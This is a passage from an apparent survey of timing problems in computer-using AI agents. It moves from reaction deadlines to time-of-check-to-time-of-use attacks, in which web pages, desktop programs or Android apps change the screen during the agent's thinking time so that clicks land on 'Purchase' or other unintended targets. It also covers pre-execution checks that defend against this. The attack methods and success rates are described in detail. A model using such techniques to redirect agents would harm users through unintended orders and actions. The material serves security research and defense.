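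Claude needed fewer than half as many steps with the interface, but watching more closely raised the average time per step from about 3.8 seconds to 9.6. That tradeoff suits a task such as taking notes in a meeting but not one with a moving target, since by the formula above a gap 2.5 times as long means the target can move only 40% as fast. In the browser games, Claude's score fell from five tasks out of ten to two, and GPT-5.4's from five to three. Li and Shi say that their interface isn't meant for real-time control and can miss events shorter than about 300 milliseconds.

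Chen and Wang also ran Chronotope on DynaCU-Bench, where it completed at most 49 of the 100 tasks. Those runs appear to have left out the sound, so the score isn't comparable with scores for the full interface. Still, it suggests that near-perfect results on five short timing tasks don't carry over to varied ones.

### Correct but late

Even an agent that notices a change immediately may be too slow to respond. In *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?*, Dong, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether such an agent can prepare its answer in advance. Their test screen shows no request for 750 milliseconds, then briefly shows a request to press F12, Enter or Esc. The agent knows a request is coming but not which key it will have to press.

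An ordinary agent takes a screenshot after the request appears and writes out its action. The prepared agent first writes a short list of conditions and responses, such as "if the prompt asks for Enter, press Enter". Writing the list takes a median of 1.8 seconds, and in the main tests the 750-millisecond countdown starts only when the list is ready. When the screen changes, the same model only has to pick the matching line, and a program presses the key. Picking a line took a median of 273 milliseconds, compared with 411 for the ordinary agent's decision. The program presses nothing if no line matches or the choice comes too late.

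With 650 milliseconds to respond, the prepared agent succeeded in 33 of 42 trials (79%) and the ordinary one in 21 (50%). Neither pressed a wrong key. Dong and colleagues had first chosen 700 milliseconds as their main test, but the ordinary agent succeeded so often at that limit that the difference wasn't significant. So they made 650 milliseconds the main test before running a fresh set of trials.

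Merely thinking ahead didn't help. An agent that predicted two steps, acted on one and then planned again scored zero, because it still had to write an answer after the request appeared, and its answers were longer. An agent that sent a fixed sequence of keys also scored zero, but it had no way to know which key to press.

Preparation works only if the agent has enough time before the request. Dong and colleagues calculated from the planner's speed and a safety margin that it would need about 2.4 seconds. To test this, they varied the length of a countdown that started before the agent began its list. The prepared agent succeeded in none of 42 trials with 1 second, 36 of 42 with 2 seconds and all 42 with 4 seconds. It also generated 3.2 times as many tokens as the ordinary agent.

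Two of the six models tested benefited. The others were too slow, wrote invalid lists or picked the wrong line. The second model to benefit, Qwen3.6-35B, scored 78% when prepared and 34% otherwise, but in its first block of trials the ordinary agent pressed a wrong key 57% of the time. The gap between the two scores therefore reflects wrong answers as well as correct answers that came too late.

The prepared agent also took wrong actions. In a version with five possible keys, it pressed a wrong key in 15 of 42 trials when its list had room for seven responses. It had filled the spare places with entries for an "unknown prompt" that still pressed a key.

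On 39 DynaCU-Bench tasks with deadlines, preparation didn't help overall. The prepared agent completed six tasks and the ordinary agent completed seven. Four of the prepared agent's successes were on tasks the ordinary agent failed, all on live dashboards where the possible responses could be listed beforehand. The ordinary agent completed five tasks that the prepared agent failed, which involved several steps, or a value or position that the page revealed late. A list of fixed responses can't include a click on a button whose position isn't known yet, so preparation wouldn't help with the click on the kettle page.

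How much half-second deadlines matter also depends on how common they are. Dong and colleagues collected 19 documented time limits, of which only five were under a second. Some of those five are probably irrelevant to agents. For example, Windows allows half a second between the two clicks of a double-click, but a harness can send both with one command. Ten of the other limits run from 2 to 10 seconds, such as the 5 seconds that a Windows 11 notification stays on screen. Dong and colleagues' ordinary agent, with a median response time of 567 milliseconds, could usually meet those limits. The agents that Li and Shi describe might not, because they look at the screen only every 3 to 5 seconds.

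### What a delayed agent has to remember

Researchers in reinforcement learning studied delay long before language models used computers. Their standard model relies on the Markov property, which means the current state and action contain everything relevant to predicting the next state. Delay breaks this property from the agent's point of view, because the last state it observed is old and some of its actions have had effects it hasn't observed yet.

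The usual repair is to enlarge what counts as the state. If observations arrive Δ steps late, the agent keeps the last state it observed and every action it has issued since:

$$x_t = (s_{t-\Delta},\ a_{t-\Delta},\ \dots,\ a_{t-1})$$

*Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation* (Liotet, Maran and colleagues, 2022) explains that this enlarged state restores the Markov property, so an agent that uses it can in principle learn the best policy available under the delay. The same state works if observations arrive on time but actions take effect late. *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (2021) describes this case as a queue, in which the oldest pending action takes effect next, whatever the agent chooses now.

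The number of enlarged states is |S||A|^Δ, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and Δ is the delay in steps. Anthropic's desktop tool has 17 kinds of action, so a delay of three steps multiplies the number of states by 4,913, even ignoring where each click lands. Many methods therefore use the enlarged state to calculate a probability for each state the environment could be in now. Researchers call this set of probabilities a belief. Liotet and colleagues avoid an explicit estimate by training a delayed agent to copy an expert that acts without delay.

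This theory applies only partly to computer use. It assumes that the agent observed the whole state at some earlier time, but a screenshot doesn't show the whole state. For example, the agent needs at least two screenshots to tell how fast the balloon is moving. Liu and colleagues note that their DynamicGUIBench tasks sometimes lack the Markov property because the relevant information appears between screenshots. The simple version of the theory also assumes a constant delay, but a model takes longer when it writes more. Even an agent that remembers the right things has to infer what has happened since its last screenshot. It can work out where a drifting balloon has probably gone, but it can only estimate the odds that a banner has appeared if the banner loads at an unpredictable moment.

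*Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Ramstedt and Pal, 2019) studies delay caused by the agent's own thinking. Standard training assumes that the environment does not change while the agent chooses an action. In the paper's version, the agent has exactly one time step to choose, and its previous action takes effect during that step. The agent's state therefore includes both the environment's current state and that previous action, which is mathematically the same as a constant delay of one step. Soft Actor-Critic, a leading algorithm of the time, did worse on simulated control tasks when the environment kept changing while the agent chose. The paper's own algorithm, designed for this setting, did better than Soft Actor-Critic in both the standard and real-time versions. A computer-using agent could fit this scheme if each time step lasted as long as a model call, but it would then act only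 once every few seconds.

Robots can't pause the world either, but their designers have made more progress with the problem. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) deals with models that plan a short sequence of movements at a time. A robot that stops to compute each sequence moves in jerks. It can instead compute the next sequence while carrying out the current one, but the two may not join up, for example if the current one goes over an obstacle and the next goes under it.

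A method called real-time chunking starts from the movements that the robot will certainly make before the new plan is ready. At 50 movements per second and a delay of 300 milliseconds, that is 15 movements. The method fixes those 15 at the start of the new plan and has the model fill in the rest so that the motion continues smoothly. The filled-in movements stay close to the old plan at first, and the new observation has more influence on later ones. A robot using this method could light a match despite delays of more than 300 milliseconds, and it completed the same motion 20% faster than one that stopped to compute.

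Robotics researchers still use the method. *Pixel* (2026) describes a mobile robot that uses a version of it and also converts each planned movement into a fixed position in the room, so the plan still refers to the same places as the robot moves. Similarly, an element reference identifies the same button when the page layout shifts. *FutureRTC* (2026) addresses the remaining weakness that each new plan is based on an observation made before the robot reaches the plan's starting point.

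Computer-using agents could also compute while the environment keeps changing, but committing to the next few actions in advance is riskier for them. A robot arm that drifts slightly off course can correct itself with the next plan. A click on "Buy" places the order, so an agent has more reason to wait until the last moment to commit to it.

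## Attacks that use the delay between looking and acting

An online shop that expects an agent to think for several seconds can change its page during that time. The agent then chooses a sensible action for the page it observed, but its click has a different effect on the changed page. Security researchers call this kind of flaw time-of-check to time-of-use, or TOCTOU. MITRE's *CWE-367*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of software weaknesses, applies the term when a program checks a resource before using it, but the resource can change in between "in a way that invalidates the results of the check".

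### The file that changes after the check

The classic example is the file swap mentioned earlier, which involves `access`, a Unix call dating from 1979. Some Unix programs run with their owner's privileges, often the system administrator's, no matter who starts them. Before such a program opens a file for a user, it should check whether that user may read it. It passes the file's path to `access` and, if the user has permission, passes the same path to another call, `open`. If the user replaces the file with a link to a private file between the two calls, `open` follows the link with the owner's privileges, which can let the user read the private file.

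*Fixing Races for Fun and Profit* (Dean and Hu, 2004) proved that extra checks can't fully protect a program from attacks between checking a file and using it, under three assumptions. The program can check permission only by path, no call both checks a file and returns a fixed reference to it, and the attacker can always swap files in time. The attacker puts the harmless file in place before every check and the private file before every other step. Each check succeeds, and the other steps all find the same private file, so the program never detects an inconsistency. The proof applies to anything else that meets similar assumptions.

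The attack was often hard to time. On computers with one processor, Dean and Hu succeeded 14 times in a million attempts under FreeBSD and once in 1.5 million under Linux, because the program usually gets from the check to the use before the attacker's code can run. On a machine with two processors, where the program and the attacker's code can run at once, they succeeded in about 12% of attempts. An agent is more like the two-processor machine, because the page keeps running while the model computes its next action, and the gap between looking and acting lasts for seconds.

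### The condition for an agent

For an agent, the check is the observation and the use is the action. Jiang and colleagues define a TOCTOU vulnerability with the binding introduced earlier, where s_c is the state at the observation and s_u the state when the action takes effect:

$$s_c \neq s_u \ \land\ \mathrm{Bind}(a, s_c) \neq \mathrm{Bind}(a, s_u)$$

The symbol ∧ means "and". The second half of the condition implies the first, because an action can't have two different bindings in the same state. The condition doesn't require an attacker, so a banner that loads late by accident also meets it.

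On the kettle page, the moved button meets the condition if the agent clicks by coordinate, but not if it clicks `ref_7`.

A changed price is a less clear case, because the click still reaches the same button. The condition covers it only if the click refers to the offer beside the button as well as to the button. That reading is reasonable, since the order commits the user to the price, but the harness can't determine from the action that the click refers to the offer, because the action contains no price.

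Expiry doesn't really fit Jiang and colleagues' condition. Suppose the shop issues a login code, 4821, that is valid for 30 seconds. After 30 seconds, the action "type 4821 into the code field" still refers to the same digits and the same field, and only the server's response has changed. They include expiry anyway, describing it as a change in whether the step is valid. It would fit their condition if the action were "type the code on the screen" and the page had replaced the code with a new one, as in the authenticator task in *One Step, Four Clocks*. MITRE's wording covers both cases, because the expiry invalidates what the agent checked.

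A condition that covers all three cases would look at the action's effect instead of its target. Let G(a, s) be true when action a, carried out in state s, does what the user asked for. The failure is then

$$G(a, s_c) \text{ is true and } G(a, s_u) \text{ is false}$$

The drawback is that this also includes every action that merely comes too late. An expired code can deny the user a service by locking the agent out or trapping it in endless retries, but it doesn't cause a purchase, so it makes sense to count expiry separately from redirected clicks and broken price limits.

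### Four premises

The case that agents are vulnerable rests on four premises:

1. The agent takes time to choose an action.
2. Something other than the agent can change the environment during that time.
3. The action refers to, or depends on, something that can change, such as a position, a price or a code.
4. Nothing joins the observation and the action into a single step that other changes can't interrupt.

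If all four hold, an action can be right when the agent observes the page and wrong when it takes effect. Someone who controls the change can also choose what the action does instead. A complete remedy has to make at least one premise false:

| Premise | Kind of remedy | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing takes time | A faster model, or a response prepared in advance | Some delay remains |
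| Others can change the environment | Freezing the page, or keeping other programs off the machine | The shop's server can still change the price |
| The action depends on something changeable | An element reference, or an order that states its own price limit | A reference fixes the button but not the price |
| Nothing joins check and use | A browser that acts only if a stated condition still holds | Browsers don't offer this to agents |

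Checking the page again just before the click gives an attacker less time to act between the check and the click, but it doesn't completely rule out any of the premises. By Dean and Hu's argument, it can't stop an attacker who always gets the timing right.

### Ten browser agents

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on DYNWEB, a set of nine web pages they built and five cases from real websites. The pages they built change on a fixed schedule. They assume the attacker owns the site, plants no instructions for the agent, and has to keep the page working normally for human visitors.

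| Type of change | Built pages | Real websites |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | A subscription pop-up covers a link; a carousel moves to another advert; an advert loads in a product's place | Rotating promotions on eBay and Amazon |
| Data | A ticket rises from $500 to $700 when the limit is $600; a rising share price falls; an item sells out; an auction bid passes the limit | Prices on Yahoo Finance and CoinMarketCap; a shared Google Sheet |
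| Expiry | A one-time login code runs out; a CAPTCHA times out | None |

All ten agents failed every data and expiry case. On layout, three agents passed all five cases and the other seven failed all five:

| Agents | Receive | Act on | Layout failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | Page structure | Elements | 0 of 5 |
| WebVoyager, Browser-Use | Structure and screenshots | Elements | 0 of 5 |
| Midscene | Structure and screenshots | Coordinates | 5 of 5 |
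| Six others | Screenshots | Coordinates | 5 of 5 |

Midscene receives the page's structure, as the three successful agents do, but it clicks at fixed coordinates, and it failed every layout case. This suggests that observing the structure isn't enough if the click still goes to a fixed position. Midscene is only one agent, and the ten differ in other ways too, but the result is what the definition of binding predicts.

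Element actions aren't safe against every layout change, though. A carousel that keeps the same element but swaps its picture and link would presumably mislead an agent that holds a reference to that element.

Each agent got the same result every time it faced a given type of change. This suggests that the scheduled changes reliably happened while the agents were thinking. The results therefore show that the weakness exists, but not how often agents encounter it on ordinary sites. The researchers scored only whether the mismatch occurred, because the harm depends on what an attacker does next.

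The cases that use real data are weaker evidence than the built ones. On Yahoo Finance and CoinMarketCap, the agent fails if the price it reports is out of date when it answers. These prices change every few seconds, so a slow agent can hardly pass, and a person reading out a price might fail too. In the Google Sheets case, the agent fails if its entry conflicts with another user's edit. None of these cases involves an attacker. Jiang and colleagues write that the built and real cases gave consistent results, but they didn't test expiry on a real site, so that claim can't apply to it.

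### Desktops

In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) measured the time from screenshot to action on an Ubuntu desktop operated by Claude Opus 4.6. Across ten OSWorld tasks, it averaged 6.51 seconds, with a standard deviation of 3.59 seconds and a range of 3.18 to 13.23 seconds.

The attacker in this study already has a program running on the machine under the user's account, though without administrator privileges. Xu tested three ways for it to redirect a click, each starting one second after the screenshot:

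| What appears | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A window that fills the screen | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |
| A small window over the "Place Order" button | 100% | 57.8% | 0% |
| An invisible layer over the web page | 100% | 91.1% | 100% |

A grounding error seems to have protected Qwen, so its 0% doesn't show that it noticed the attack. Xu had positioned the small window where Claude tends to click, and Qwen clicked 5 to 20 pixels below the window's edge. Since the window covered the button, Qwen would probably have missed the real button as well. Xu expects that a window positioned for each model would succeed almost every time, but didn't test this.

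The results for the full-screen window are harder to interpret. The paper describes the window as appearing after the screenshot, but its summary lists it as visible in the screenshot. In related trials, Xu used a dialog in the middle of the screen, and Claude usually reported that it couldn't continue and didn't click, so it had almost certainly seen the dialog. Some of these trials may therefore have tested how an agent handles a visible obstruction rather than the delay between looking and acting. The other two attacks test timing more clearly because nothing unusual was visible when the agent took its screenshot.

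Xu also describes a benchmark of 50 scenarios, but each figure in the table comes from only three tasks, each repeated 15 times. For the small window, the three tasks were versions of one checkout page with different wording on the attacker's window, so a score of 100% means that one attack worked reliably on one page.

The tests also timed each change from the screenshot. A real attacker would have to detect or guess when the agent takes one, but because the gap is at least three seconds, a rough guess might be enough.

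### Phones

*Mind the Gap* (Qian, Qian et al., 2026) tested six open-source Android agents against a malicious app that has none of the permissions Android classes as dangerous, such as sending text messages. The user asks the agent to do something harmless in this app, such as write a note. While the agent is deciding where to tap, the app opens a shopping app, and the tap meant for "new note" lands on "Purchase". This works because Android lets one app open another and delivers a tap to whatever is at that position. A tap can also land on the wrong button by accident, such as when an incoming call puts an "answer" button where the agent was about to press "send".

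A single redirected tap succeeded every time against all six agents. The researchers then tried 15 harmful tasks, some of which needed several taps, including installing an app, sending a text message and deleting files:

| Agent | Average gap, by task | Harmful tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile-Agent-v3 | 10.96–15.43 s | 15 of 15 |
| Droidrun | 10.95–11.98 s | 15 of 15 |
| mobile-use | 9.90–11.19 s | 14 of 14 |
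| mobiagent | 5.50–5.58 s | 13 of 14 |
| AutoGLM | 4.18–5.18 s | 13 of 15 |
| AppAgent | not reported | 10 of 15 |

The totals leave out one task that mobile-use didn't support and one that mobiagent didn't support. AppAgent's five failures were all on tasks that needed several taps. Droidrun and AppAgent choose a control from the phone's element tree but tap the coordinates of its centre, so they have the same weakness as Midscene. Each agent's gap between looking and acting was fairly stable, so an attacker could measure it in advance on a similar phone.

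Longer attacks rely on the agent trying to return to its task when it finds itself in the wrong app, which gives the malicious app another chance to redirect a tap. Three agents always returned, while mobile-use and AutoGLM did so 45.7% of the time. Confirmation dialogs hindered the attacks because the agents declined them in 59 of 60 trials, but when the app displayed misleading text beforehand, the agents accepted them in 34 of 60.

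Qian and colleagues also state that forced reasoning delays, which some agents use as a safety measure, give attackers more time to act. They don't report an experiment that varies the delay, but the claim follows because two extra seconds of reasoning between the screenshot and the tap give the screen two more seconds to change. A pause before the screenshot doesn't have this effect. Asking the user for approval can add several minutes. If the agent then acts on the screenshot it took before asking, the user may have approved an action on a screen that has since changed.

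The researchers did observe a related problem with another safety measure, which limits the agent to certain apps. When a different app appeared, the agent treated it as an error and went straight back to the malicious one. This made attacks with several steps more reliable, although they don't report by how much.

### Changes between tool calls

In a separate paper with the same main title, *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) studied agents that call functions instead of operating a screen. For example, an agent might call one function to read a calendar, find that 3 pm is free, and call another to book a meeting then. If a colleague takes the slot between the two calls, the agent acts on outdated information.

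The benchmark TOCTOU-Bench adapts AgentDojo, an existing set of tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office software. It leaves out tasks about planted instructions and tasks that need only one call, which reduces the set from 97 to 66. The researchers read the reference sequence of calls for each remaining task and judged whether a later call depended on something that an earlier call had read and that could have changed since. They labelled 56 of the 66 tasks as potentially vulnerable. When GPT-4o planned the tasks, 55 of its 66 plans had the flaw.

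They also report vulnerabilities in only 12% of the runs the agent carried out, and don't explain why this is so far below the 83% of plans. The 12% may include only cases their automatic detector found. The detector caught 14% of vulnerable plans, and 14% of 55 is about eight, which is 12% of 66.

No attacker took part in these tests. A label means only that a change between the calls could matter, whether or not anyone could make it. In the Slack tasks, the vulnerable calls were 1.7 seconds apart on average, a shorter gap than in the desktop and phone studies.

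Jiang and colleagues contrast this work with their own, in which the page changes within a single step. The contrast is smaller than it sounds, because reading the calendar is also an observation and booking the meeting is an action, with the model thinking in between. The bigger difference arises when an agent relies on something it read many steps ago. An agent buying the kettle may have looked at the page five seconds before it clicks "Buy" but read the returns policy on another page two minutes earlier. Looking at the kettle page again would reveal a change in the price but not in the policy.

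### Who could carry out these attacks

Few studies have examined timing attacks so far. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey from July 2026, found two papers on them, one by Lilienthal and Hong and the other by Jiang and colleagues. It describes the second as covering "many real websites", but that paper covered only five. The desktop and Android studies add more direct tests of attacks, but all four studies took place under test conditions, so they can't show how often anyone attacks real users this way.

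The four studies also assume very different attackers:

| Study | What the attacker needs | What the attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | A website that the agent visits | An unintended click, order or bid on that site |
| Xu | A program running under the user's account | A click or order that the user didn't intend |
| Qian and colleagues | An installed app that the user asks the agent to use | Actions that Android doesn't let the app perform |
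| Lilienthal and Hong | A way to change the same files, messages or accounts | An agent that acts on outdated information |

The website attack is the easiest to attempt, because anyone can run a site and wait for agents to visit. Jones and colleagues assume a similar attacker, who controls content but not the agent. The gain is limited because the attacker controls only one site. A dishonest shop could also overcharge without any timing, by displaying £24 and charging £34. Changing the price just before the order arrives gives the shop an excuse, because the page did display £34 at that moment.

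The desktop attack is the least convincing as a new danger, because a program that already runs under the user's account can usually read the user's files. On X11, the display system in Xu's tests, it can often also send clicks to other windows, so it may not need the agent. The program might still use the agent to hide the attack, because the agent's log would record an ordinary click on "Place Order".

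The Android attack is the strongest example because the app gains abilities that the operating system specifically denies it. None of the 67 scanners on VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, flagged the test app. But the attack can work only if the user installs the app and asks an agent to use it, and the attacker knows where the other app's buttons appear on that kind of phone. For attacks with several steps, the other app also has to keep its place while it is in the background. An attacker who meets these conditions needs far fewer attempts than Dean and Hu did with files, because the agent gives the app several seconds to act.

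## Checking the screen just before acting

A harness can check the page again just before it clicks, and cancel the click if the page has changed since the agent's observation. Researchers call this pre-execution validation. It doesn't shorten the delay between the observation and the click, but it can detect changes that happen during that delay.

### The procedure

The basic algorithm has four steps:

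1. **Record.** When the harness captures the observation, it keeps something to compare with later, such as the screenshot.
2. **Watch.** While the model thinks, the harness logs changes to the page. Some versions skip this step.
3. **Compare.** When the model returns an action, the harness reads the log or compares the current screen with the recorded one.
4. **Act or stop.** If nothing has changed, the harness carries out the action. Otherwise it cancels the action, then alerts the user or gives the model a new observation.

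Let s_c be the state at the observation, s_v the state when the harness makes its comparison, and s_u the state when the action takes effect. The check can detect changes between s_c and s_v, but not between s_v and s_u.

A log of changes and a pair of screenshots can lead a harness to different decisions. If a carousel cycles through all its slides while the model thinks and returns to the first, the log contains several changes but the screenshots match. The click would be safe, so a harness that uses the log stops unnecessarily.

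### In the browser

Jiang and colleagues built a version for web agents using two built-in browser features, MutationObserver and ResizeObserver. MutationObserver reports changes to the DOM. From these, the harness logs elements that appear or disappear, changes to text, and changes to selected attributes, such as a link's address or whether a button is disabled. It is designed to ignore changes that affect only appearance, such as a new background colour. ResizeObserver reports when a visible element changes size. Just before each action, the harness reads both logs. If either contains an entry, it cancels the action and alerts the user.

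Jiang and colleagues expect ResizeObserver to catch overlays that leave the DOM unchanged, but an overlay doesn't usually resize what it covers. A button that moves down 90 pixels also keeps its size. The banner on the kettle page would still trigger the check, because the script that inserts it adds an element to the DOM. Neither feature detects a new drawing on a canvas, or a price that has changed on the shop's server but not yet on the page. The harness also can't monitor the inside of frames from other websites, where many adverts appear.

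The researchers added the check to OpenAI's sample agent, which had failed all 14 of their test cases. The check reduced failures to zero. They ran each case ten times and counted it as a failure if the mismatch occurred even once. Warning the model in the prompt to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference, because it still chose its action from an old observation. The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step. The page could still change undetected in the roughly 0.13 seconds between the check and the click, because the harness sends them as separate commands.

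The 0% is a good result for safety, but an agent that never clicked anything would also score 0%. Prices on Yahoo Finance change constantly, so nearly every check would find a change, and the agent may never have reported a price. A countdown on a login page would have the same effect, because every tick changes the text.

### On the desktop

DOM monitors can't detect a window that another program opens over the browser. Xu therefore takes a second screenshot before each click and applies three tests:

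- **Around the target.** The harness compares a square of 160 by 160 pixels around the planned click, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. It cancels the click if the score is below 0.92.
- **On the rest of the screen.** It cancels the click if more than 0.2% of the other pixels have clearly changed in brightness.
- **In the list of windows.** It cancels the click if a new window has a word such as "security" or "warning" in its title.

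Xu tried the check on Claude Opus 4.6 with 45 trials of each change:

| What appears after the screenshot | Clicks cancelled | Test that detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Banner in the corner | 45 of 45 | Rest of the screen |
| Dialog in the middle | 45 of 45 | Rest of the screen |
| Window that fills the screen | 45 of 45 | Target in 30, rest of the screen in 15 |
| Small window over the button | 45 of 45 | Target |
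| Invisible layer over the page | 1 of 45 | Rest of the screen, by chance |

The window list added nothing in these trials, because the screenshots alone were enough to detect every window. Comparing the lists would also have missed the small window, which was on both because it was already open but hidden when the agent took its first screenshot.

The invisible layer changes no pixels, so comparing screenshots can't detect it. An unrelated browser animation caused the one cancelled click. Xu suggests also comparing the page's DOM, but didn't build that test.

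The desktop check can also miss small visible changes. On Xu's 1,920 by 1,080 pixel screen, the second test ignores any change covering fewer than about 4,100 pixels, the area of a square 64 pixels wide. When a price rises from £24 to £34, only one digit changes. If the price is more than 80 pixels from the click, it is also outside the first test's square, and the desktop check would probably let the purchase through. The browser check would stop it because the text in the DOM has changed.

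The limit of 0.92 also leaves a smaller margin than it first appeared to. Xu chose it after harmless changes left the similarity above 0.97 and two sample attacks lowered it to 0.63 and 0.54. In the later trials, the score for the small window reached 0.89.

### How much risk remains

Suppose that relevant changes happen at random, at an average rate of λ per second. The chance of at least one in a period of Δ seconds is

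$$1 - e^{-\lambda\Delta}$$

If the screen changes once every 20 seconds on average, an illustrative rate of 0.05 per second, the chance of a change during the 6.51 seconds that Xu measured between screenshot and action is about 28%. Over the 0.13 seconds that remain after the browser check, the chance is about 0.65%. The two delays come from different systems, but the comparison shows why the check works well against accidental changes.

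The formula assumes that changes have nothing to do with the agent's timing. An attacker tries to make them coincide. Without the check, this is easy, because a change one second after the screenshot will almost always fall within the gap. With the check, the attacker has to hit the last 0.13 seconds. Jiang and colleagues model this by letting the agent's thinking time fall anywhere between a and b seconds with equal probability. If the remaining exposure is w and is shorter than that range, the attacker's best chance of success is

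$$\frac{w}{b - a}$$

They estimated the thinking time at 10 to 15 seconds, which gives 0.13/5, or 2.6%. In 1,000 real trials, a change at a fixed time succeeded twice, and one at a random time succeeded three times. Actual delays are less regular than the model assumes, which may explain why the attacks succeeded less often than predicted. These rates are low, but a site that 1,000 agents visit could still redirect about two or three of them.

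The estimate also depends on the attacker not knowing when the click is coming. Some harnesses move the pointer to the button before they click, and a page's scripts can detect that movement. If an attacker could predict the click to within 0.13 seconds, the estimated chance of success would be 100%.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested this worst case in a database where an agent proposed changes to records. They forced a second program to alter the record between the check and the write. When the check was separate from the write, 45.5% of writes were unsafe, the same share as with no check. Judging from the mix of trials, these appear to be all the trials in which the second program made a harmful change. Dean and Hu's argument about files predicts this result.

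### What the check costs

A check that stops the agent at every change also blocks many harmless actions. If the page changed every 20 seconds, the agent would need about 1.4 attempts per click on average. If it changed every two seconds, only 4% of attempts would pass, so the agent would need about 26 attempts per click, which would take almost three minutes at 6.51 seconds each. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that advert refreshes and other routine updates can cause needless pauses, but they didn't count these pauses.

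Xu did look for false alarms and found none in 30 trials without an attacker. That is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the true rate of false alarms is p, the chance of seeing none in 30 independent trials is (1 − p)³⁰. The highest rate that would still give this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1 - p)^{30} = 0.05, \quad \text{so } p \approx 0.095$$

So at 95% confidence, the true false alarm rate could be almost 10%. At that rate, 86% of tasks with 20 clicks would have at least one false alarm. In the trials with the invisible layer, the animation cancelled one click, which was in effect a false alarm rate of 1 in 45.

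After the harness cancels a bad click, the agent still has to complete the user's task, such as buying a kettle. Neither paper measured how many tasks agents completed with the check in place.

*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* supplies that measurement for the desktop version. Its researchers rebuilt Xu's check from the published description and let the agent decide again after each cancelled click. They ran each task three times, on 100 ordinary desktop tasks from OSWorld and 49 tasks from DynaCU-Bench in which the page changes while the agent works:

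| Tasks and model | Success without the check | With Xu's check |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop, MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 66.3% | 67.3% |
| Desktop, Qwen3.8-27B | 56.3% | 58.7% |
| Changing web pages, MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 39.5% | 33.3% |
| Changing web pages, Qwen3.8-27B | 34.7% | 32.0% |

On the desktop, the check did no harm. With MiMo, it cancelled 3.5 clicks per 100 steps and total time per task rose by 5%. With Qwen, total time fell by 4%. On changing pages, success fell with both models. The larger fall amounts to only about three tasks out of 49, but most of it came, as one would expect, on live dashboards, where success fell from 70.4% to 51.9% because a comparison of pixels can't distinguish a routine refresh from a change that makes the click wrong.

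The check was also slower in the rebuilt version, where the new screenshot and window list took 1.4 seconds per click. In Xu's tests, the check took less than 0.1 seconds.

### Which changes matter

A harness can't work out in general whether an action would still do what the user asked, but it can test particular conditions. Zheng and colleagues compared this approach with simpler ones on 16 operations that agents might perform on computer systems, such as restarting a job or deleting a file. In one, an agent is about to release a saved copy of data that has passed validation. The release is still safe if somebody adds an audit note to the record, but not if the copy later fails validation.

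They tested three rules, each of which the database enforced as part of the write:

| The database blocks the write if | Harmless changes blocked | Operations safely completed |
|---|---|---|
| Anything in the system has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
| The record the agent read has changed | 80% | 38.1% |
| A listed condition no longer holds | 0% | 74.4% |

None of the rules allowed an unsafe write in the main trials. The third rule let far more work be completed because it ignored audit notes and similar updates. The figures for completed work include cases in which the other program had already produced the right result. But when the researchers tested five dangers that their conditions didn't cover, the third rule failed to stop any of them.

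For the kettle, the conditions might be that the click will reach the Buy button for that kettle and that the price is at most £30. The agent could then keep working when adverts refresh. But if a script ticked the protection plan box during the delay, the agent would still buy the plan unless someone had added a condition about extras. A rule that reacts to any change would catch this without anyone having to anticipate it, but it would block most of the agent's work on a busy page.

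*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* presents NightWatch, a system designed to avoid writing conditions for each task. A small 0.8-billion-parameter model watches the screen and answers fixed questions. Before a click, the questions include whether the target is still there, whether something new covers it, and whether it has changed in a way that matters. The harness cancels the click if the probability of a problem is at least 0.8. In a colour-matching game, for example, the agent chose a cyan square, but the squares rotated during the 5.8 seconds the agent took to produce the click. The small model detected that the target had gone, and the agent chose again and solved the task.

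NightWatch raised MiMo's success on the changing web pages from 39.5% to 44.2%, whereas Xu's check had lowered it. Qwen's success stayed at 34.7%. NightWatch also interrupts the model when a new dialog or error appears and controls the timing of the next screenshot, so the gain can't be credited to the check alone. When the researchers removed only the check before clicking, MiMo's success fell to 36.1%, and the share of clicks whose target had changed rose from 3.6% to 15.9%.

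NightWatch was built for ordinary changes and wasn't tested against attackers. It checks for changes at the target and for new dialogs, so it might miss a price change elsewhere on the page. It also cancels at most two actions per step so that a busy page can't block the agent forever, but a hostile page could presumably trigger both cancellations and then redirect the third action. Instead of cancelling, a harness can sometimes update the click's position, as in *One Step, Four Clocks*.

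### Checks between tool calls

For agents that call functions, Lilienthal and Hong tested three remedies on TOCTOU-Bench.

The first method rewrites the user's request before the agent plans. If someone asks the agent to check a calendar and then book a meeting, the rewritten request tells it to confirm, immediately before booking, that the slot is free. Rewriting requests reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. Lilienthal and Hong suggest that the original requests were too specific to leave the planner much choice.

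The second, state integrity monitoring, looks for risky sequences of calls. GPT-4o reads the descriptions of an agent's tools and labels each ordered pair that could form a check followed by a use. A monitor then tracks the agent's calls and stops the agent before it completes such a pair. The monitor detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% of those in the agent's own plans. These rates are probably low because the descriptions show what each tool can do but not what the user wants or why the agent is calling the tool.

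The third remedy combines a risky pair of calls into one tool, so the second call no longer waits for the model. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average gap between the calls from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. The combined tool still needs a rule for turning the first call's result into the second call. That is easy for "book 3 pm if it is free", but "book whichever slot suits everyone best" requires the model's judgment between the calls.

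With all three defenses together, the share of runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight runs to five. The fused tools were by far the most effective, but the system uses them only on pairs the monitor has flagged, and the monitor misses most of the pairs it should flag.

### Making the browser enforce the check

Removing the last 0.13 seconds between the check and the click requires making them a single step, which only the browser can guarantee. Jiang and colleagues propose two ways to do this but did not build either.

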